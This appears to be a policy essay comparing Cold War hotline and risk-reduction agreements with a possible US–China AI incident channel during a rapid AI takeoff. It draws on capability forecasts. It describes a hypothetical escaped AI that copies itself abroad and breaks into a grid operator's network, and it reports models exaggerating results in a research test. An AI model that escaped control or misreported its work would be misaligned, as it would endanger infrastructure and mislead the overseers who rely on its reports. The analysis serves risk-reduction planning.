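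Nye's examples show that governments can learn without a crisis. After watching the Soviet Union keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons, the US Air Force decided that it might be safe to do the same. People in the same government can draw opposite lessons. In 1965 a Soviet general, Nikolai Talenskii, called the belief that nuclear war could serve politics a dangerous illusion. Rybkin, a Soviet officer, warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament".

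In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis, Weil (2011) tested three theories of learning on Khrushchev's foreign policy and compared them with other explanations, including the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics. Weil concluded that leaders are most likely to revise their beliefs after a "formative event", in this case the Cuban missile crisis. One leader and one crisis cannot establish a general rule. If Khrushchev alone had learned the lesson, it might also have been lost when he fell from power in 1964.

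It is hard to test whether leaders learned from the crisis, because the usual evidence that they did is the agreement that their learning is supposed to explain. Better evidence would be private statements of new beliefs from before they changed their policy. Historians have some evidence of this kind for Kennedy and Khrushchev, who wrote to each other about arms control as the crisis ended, but much less for the Soviet decision to accept the hotline in April 1963.

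### What a handful of cases can prove

Studying only successful agreements shows what preceded them, but not how often similar events led to no agreement. Suppose that four of twenty frightening incidents each led to an agreement, and that a fifth agreement was reached without such an incident. Then 80 percent of the agreements followed an incident, but only 20 percent of the incidents led to an agreement. After a new incident, a diplomat would need the second figure to estimate the chance of an agreement.

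The same habit makes agreements look quicker than they are, because proposals that never became agreements have no completion date and so are left out. The Pentagon's 1983 plan for a direct link between the American and Soviet militaries, for example, attracted little interest in Moscow and does not appear in the first table. An accurate average would have to account for such proposals.

McDonnell tried to avoid this bias by choosing one failure, one arrangement that worked and then collapsed, and one success, an understanding on NATO's nuclear weapons that opened the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. He concluded that rivals are more likely to cooperate, and to keep cooperating, when neither expects the other to gain an advantage, when leaders think long-term, and when cheating is hard to hide.

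These conditions fit the naval agreement and the failed warning centre. They fit the accidents agreement less well, since it has lasted although a government could easily hide an accident. McDonnell was also explaining whether states cooperate, not how long they take to agree. His three cases come from the 1950s and 1960s, before American–Soviet arms control had become routine.

Five cases are very few for seven possible causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations, and the five cases cover at most five of them. Four of the five arrangements eventually worked, but if they were a random sample of similar agreements, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

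These agreements are neither a random sample nor independent of one another. The centres copied the hotline's equipment, for example, and John Warner helped bring about both the naval agreement and the centres. Most of the surviving evidence about motives is American, so explanations for Soviet delays are often guesses.

Miller lists a dozen hotlines between other pairs, from Moscow and Paris in 1966 to Greece and Turkey in 2020, which could provide a larger sample. They include lines between India and Pakistan and between China and Japan, rivals in very different circumstances from the two superpowers. But to measure the waiting times, historians would need to know when one side first proposed each line and when the other agreed to discuss it. They would also need a list of the lines that governments proposed but never built.

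## Could the United States and China reach such an agreement during an AI takeoff?

The United States and China could probably agree on a short text about AI warnings during a takeoff, because it would not limit either side's AI, but they might not do so in time. The Moscow–Washington hotline began working 306 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, and some forecasters expect a whole takeoff to last about a year. A working channel would help most by keeping one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and would do much less to stop the AI system that had caused the accident.

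### When a takeoff might begin

Some of the earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

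Their main evidence was an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' own models had put the chance of AI contributing this much by November at less than 4 percent. Since that forecast was so far off, the model could be wrong again, in either direction.

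METR also measures AI by the length of task it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length at which models succeed half the time, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. AI did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

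A test by the research group Epoch AI in October also suggested that full automation was some way off. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips. The better method, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D", although progress had been exceptionally fast. They tested only one discovery, and newer models have since come out.

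The slowest of these forecasts comes from a panel that answered in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, said 2047. AI could automate AI research long before it could do all of these jobs, so a takeoff could begin well before 2050 even if the panel is right.

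The panel also seems to have underestimated near-term progress. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-to-four-hour tasks with 80 percent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

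None of this shows that a takeoff will begin in 2027. If it begins in the 2040s, the United States and China can negotiate at the pace of the 1980s, and they will have lost little by setting up a channel early. Planning for the 2040s would be a much worse mistake if the takeoff began in 2027.

### The hotline's 306 days at today's pace

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.4 in the 235 days (7.7 months, or 2.1 doublings) between the end of the crisis and the signing of the hotline agreement. By the time the line was working, 306 days after the crisis ended, the factor would be about 7. The table applies the same rate to the slower agreements.

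| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, crisis to signature | 235 days | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| Hotline, crisis to working line | 306 days | 2.8 | 7 times |
| Accidents agreement, proposal to signature | 17 months | 4.7 | 26 times |
| Risk reduction centres, proposal to opening | 28½ months | 7.9 | 240 times |
| Median Cold War and post-Cold War case, proposal to working arrangement | About 3 years | 10 | 1,000 times |

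If AI could complete 27-hour tasks when the talks began, it would be completing tasks of about three working weeks when the governments signed and nearly five working weeks when the hotline opened. An agreement based on what AI could do at the start of the talks might not cover the main danger by the end.

The growth factors are more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is 10 percent too long or too short, task lengths would grow by a factor of between about 6 and 9 over 306 days.

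The calculation is still only an illustration. An AI that can complete tasks seven times as long is not seven times as dangerous or seven times as fast at research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which task length, if any, would show that AI could replace a company's programmers. The tasks also favour AI's strengths. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

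More importantly, a constant doubling time leaves out the feedback that defines a takeoff. If each doubling took a quarter less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, task length would grow about 18-fold instead of 7-fold in 306 days. A shortage of computing power would slow growth.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate into an intelligence explosion. Better AI supplies more research labour, but experiments also need computing power, which could limit progress. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without hitting this limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views of it. The limit could still take effect later, and Davidson thinks an explosion is far from inevitable.

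In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that real progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. If a frightening event at the start of a one-year takeoff prompted a new agreement, and setting up the line took about ten months, as it did for the hotline, the line would be working for only the last two months of the takeoff. In an 18-month takeoff, it would be working for about the last eight.

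Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up the AI incident channel. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union took 147 days to go from accepting the idea of a hotline to opening it. The same interval counted from 25 September 2026 ends on 19 February 2027. One of the AI Futures Project's models gives February 2027 as its median date for a superhuman AI researcher, though most of the group's other methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The channel could therefore open before a takeoff even on fairly short forecasts, if the two governments work as quickly as Kennedy's and Khrushchev's diplomats did.

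### Why the two governments might agree

A warning channel needs an office, duty officers and a secure connection in each country. It doesn't restrict any AI system, chip or company, and both governments can copy from Cold War agreements and recent proposals. The two governments agreed on the channel in principle only four months after Trump and Xi launched their AI dialogue in May 2026.

The September agreement came sooner than some specialists expected. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that a "crisis management mechanism" was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase of the talks. They wanted a regular exchange between technical experts, with neither side bargaining for concessions. The White House announced the incident channel ten weeks later. Their pessimism was partly justified, though,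 because the mechanism they had in mind, proposed by the analyst Paul Triolo, would also have set "red lines" on matters such as cyber operations and the theft of AI models. The September agreement set none.

Experts in both countries also worry about the same dangers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements about AI that might escape human control. A Peking University paper predicted that the default result of an intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". A Chinese standards body told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that took extreme risks seriously, so their collection cannot show how common such views are.

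In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The areas of overlap included the unreliability of AI systems. They finished the comparison in June 2024, before the change of administration in Washington, but Xi has since repeated the concern about control, urging countries in July 2026 to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

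A takeoff might make a warning line more attractive. As AI systems became more capable and more common, each government would have more unexplained events to ask about and more to fear from misjudging their cause. Even a government that distrusted its rival's general intentions could still want an explanation for an intrusion into its electricity network.

Rapid AI progress is also less of a problem for a warning agreement than for a limit. Ruhl argues that measures between the two countries have to be "future proof", because a rule about today's capabilities may be relevant for only a few months. A duty to report an AI system that its operators cannot stop would still make sense after several new generations of models, but a cap on the size of training runs might not, since companies could find ways to build the same capability with less computing power.

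The governments could also start with a smaller step than a full agreement. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that the relevant agencies first name emergency contact points and later develop them into a more formal system. The governments could exchange contact details within days if their leaders wanted to. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea has at least some support among Chinese specialists.

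### What might prevent an agreement

The hotline followed a crisis that both leaders understood and feared, but a takeoff may never produce such a crisis. The table compares the missile crisis with a possible AI emergency during a takeoff.

| | Cuban missile crisis | AI emergency during a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Photographs of missile sites | Computer logs, test results and estimates |
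| Who has the evidence first | Governments | Usually a company |
| Who can end the danger | Kennedy and Khrushchev, by giving orders | Perhaps nobody, if the AI has copied itself |
| What each side wants to hide | Military plans and intelligence sources | Research methods, progress and security flaws |
| How people know it is over | The missiles leave Cuba | They may not know |

Evidence for a takeoff could be hard to interpret. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A president would find it difficult to treat such evidence as an emergency, and the other country's leader would not have seen it.

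Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The decision was commercially reasonable and arguably responsible, but it left officials in Beijing with METR's conclusions and few of the reasons for them. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, by contrast, the United States could show the United Nations its photographs of Soviet missile sites.

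Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Cold War governments owned the missiles and employed the people who looked after them. An American president today would have to learn from a company what had gone wrong, and the company's staff might still disagree about it.

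Fear of theft gives governments another reason for secrecy. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. American officials who shared this view would want to tell China less as a takeoff approached. They might withhold even safety information if it gave clues to how a model worked.

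The country in the lead may also prefer to wait. If its advantage is growing, it can expect a stronger bargaining position in six months. At METR's rate, a six-month lead means one side's AI can complete tasks about three times as long as the other's, and a takeoff would widen the gap. The country behind could fear that any agreement would keep it behind permanently. These are much stronger objections to limits on AI than to warnings, because a country can report an accident without giving up its lead.

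Relations could also deteriorate faster than diplomats can work. Xiao describes such a cycle in the summer of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that came surprisingly close to the best American systems, and people in Washington debated whether Chinese firms had copied capabilities from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions. Meanwhile, a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. The two governments still agreed in principle on the incident channel that September, but this level of distrust could make the details harder to settle, particularly any duty to describe a security flaw.

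Even governments that want an agreement can send the wrong people to negotiate it. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute part of the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to trade. A mismatch like this could delay an agreement by several months, which would matter little in an ordinary negotiation but a great deal in a one-year takeoff.

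Finally, Beijing may not answer a call, as happened in several earlier crises. A frightened Chinese leadership did take a reassuring American call in 2020, so Beijing might be more likely to answer if a takeoff alarmed it. But Chinese officers need time to get permission from above, which would still be a problem if the AI system was spreading within hours.

The easiest step would be to finish the channel that the two governments have already announced. Detailed reporting duties would be harder to agree on because each government would have to extract information from its companies. Limits and inspection would be hardest, and nothing in the history of the Cold War agreements suggests that rivals could negotiate them from scratch during a one-year takeoff.

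### A suspected loss of control

An agreement that requires little of the United States and China can be easy to reach, but it may achieve little for the same reason. If either country suspected a loss of control over an AI system, it could warn the other.

Suppose engineers at a company in California discover at two in the morning that an AI system has been copying itself to rented computers abroad. Some are in Singapore. Others belong to a Chinese cloud company whose customers include an electricity grid operator, and the AI has started breaking into the operator's network.

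In the first hour, the most useful message would be a short one that gave the addresses of the computers involved, stated that the American government had not ordered the intrusion, and confirmed that engineers were trying to stop it. Xiao warns that governments may have limited time and information to distinguish a technical failure from a deliberate attack. Chinese officials who had just found an intruder in the electricity grid would face that problem, and the message might persuade them to delay retaliation while they checked.

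It could also help to contain the AI, but only if both governments had prepared. The company would have to call the American duty office before it fully understood the problem. The Chinese duty officer would need authority to call the cloud company directly and ask it to disconnect the computers. If senior leaders had to approve that request first, the AI could easily have moved to other computers by then. Ruhl's scenario allows only a few minutes, so officials could carry out only decisions their leaders had already made.

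During the first day, engineers would have time to exchange details. The American company could send digital fingerprints of the stolen files, which are short codes that identify exact copies without revealing their contents. Chinese companies could then search their computers for matches. This would find exact copies, but if the AI changed its files even slightly, the fingerprints would no longer match. Chinese engineers could also report what the AI had done on Chinese computers, which the Americans could not see.

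Officials would need to make a separate call about the copies in Singapore, because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing. They would also have to warn hospitals, banks and grid operators in both countries. Tools and knowledge that would help one country may be in the other. Xiao writes, for example, that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident. The model was free to download, so this required no government agreement.

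Over the first month, speed would no longer be the main difficulty, since ordinary diplomatic messages arrive well within that time. The Chinese government would want to know whether any copies had survived, whether the company had fixed the fault and whether it had resumed training. The Americans could offer assurances on all three points but could not prove them with messages.

Proof would require access that the Cold War agreements avoided. Inspectors, or monitoring equipment that both sides trusted, would have to check data centre records. The governments would need to agree which systems were too dangerous to run and who could order a shutdown. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2023 recommendation by scientists from both countries for "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would require immediately terminating an AI system, "including all copies". Companies would have to build the means to do that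 before an accident. If anyone can download a model, as is the case with most Chinese models, its developer cannot recall the copies.

A warning line would be even less useful if the AI worked as its owners intended. Suppose an American company used it to make several years of military progress in a few months. China might feel more threatened than by any accident, but there would be no incident to report. An American assurance that it planned no attack would be hard to believe, as CIA analysts noted about Khrushchev's assurances in 1961. Only limits that China could verify would address the fear directly. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause development before this point and governments to follow with an international agreement. Such an agreement would be much closer to the nuclear test ban, which stalled over inspections, than to the hotline.

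The first hour still matters, because a war that began over a misread accident could be a catastrophe in itself and would end any hope of cooperation against the AI.

### Misleading warnings and false comfort

A government could use the channel to lie, for instance by blaming a runaway agent for a deliberate hack, but a sincere mistake may be more dangerous. During a takeoff, engineers would probably use AI to investigate incidents because people would be too slow. In Owen and Bye's test, both models exaggerated their success. Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, in its words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up. If an AI investigator wrongly reported that it had removed every copy of an escaped system, Washington might pass the error to Beijing in good faith, and Chinese engineers could then stop looking for copies.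 A warning should therefore state which facts a person has checked.

A truthful warning could also cause alarm. If Washington reported that an American AI had escaped from its developer and broken through a Chinese grid operator's security, Beijing would learn how capable the most advanced American systems had become. Chinese leaders might respond by accelerating their own work or trying to steal the system. This risk would often be smaller than it looks, because China would probably have noticed an AI in its electricity grid anyway.

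The two sides would also have to be sure who was sending each message. AI can imitate a familiar voice, and a system good at hacking might forge an email. Single-use keys like those of the 1963 hotline would address this fairly well, because a message encrypted with the right key is very likely to be genuine unless somebody has stolen the key.

False comfort is harder to prevent. If the line stayed quiet, leaders might conclude that nothing had gone wrong, even if a company had failed to notice an incident or decided not to report it. They might also believe that setting up the channel had dealt with the danger, and put off harder measures. Several governments have raised a similar objection to nuclear risk reduction, fearing that it could replace disarmament.

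The Cold War offers some evidence against the fear that small agreements use up leaders' willingness to reach larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limited nuclear test ban less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum, and a treaty banning a class of missiles within three months of the agreement on risk reduction centres. But American and Soviet leaders had wanted these treaties for some time, whereas Trump was reluctant in September 2026 to add AI guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

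Regular contact would reduce several of these risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. If the two offices exchanged weekly reports, even when they had no incidents to list, each would have to ask its own companies for information every week. An officer who received a warning would know the person who had sent it. A missing report would also give the other office a reason to call.
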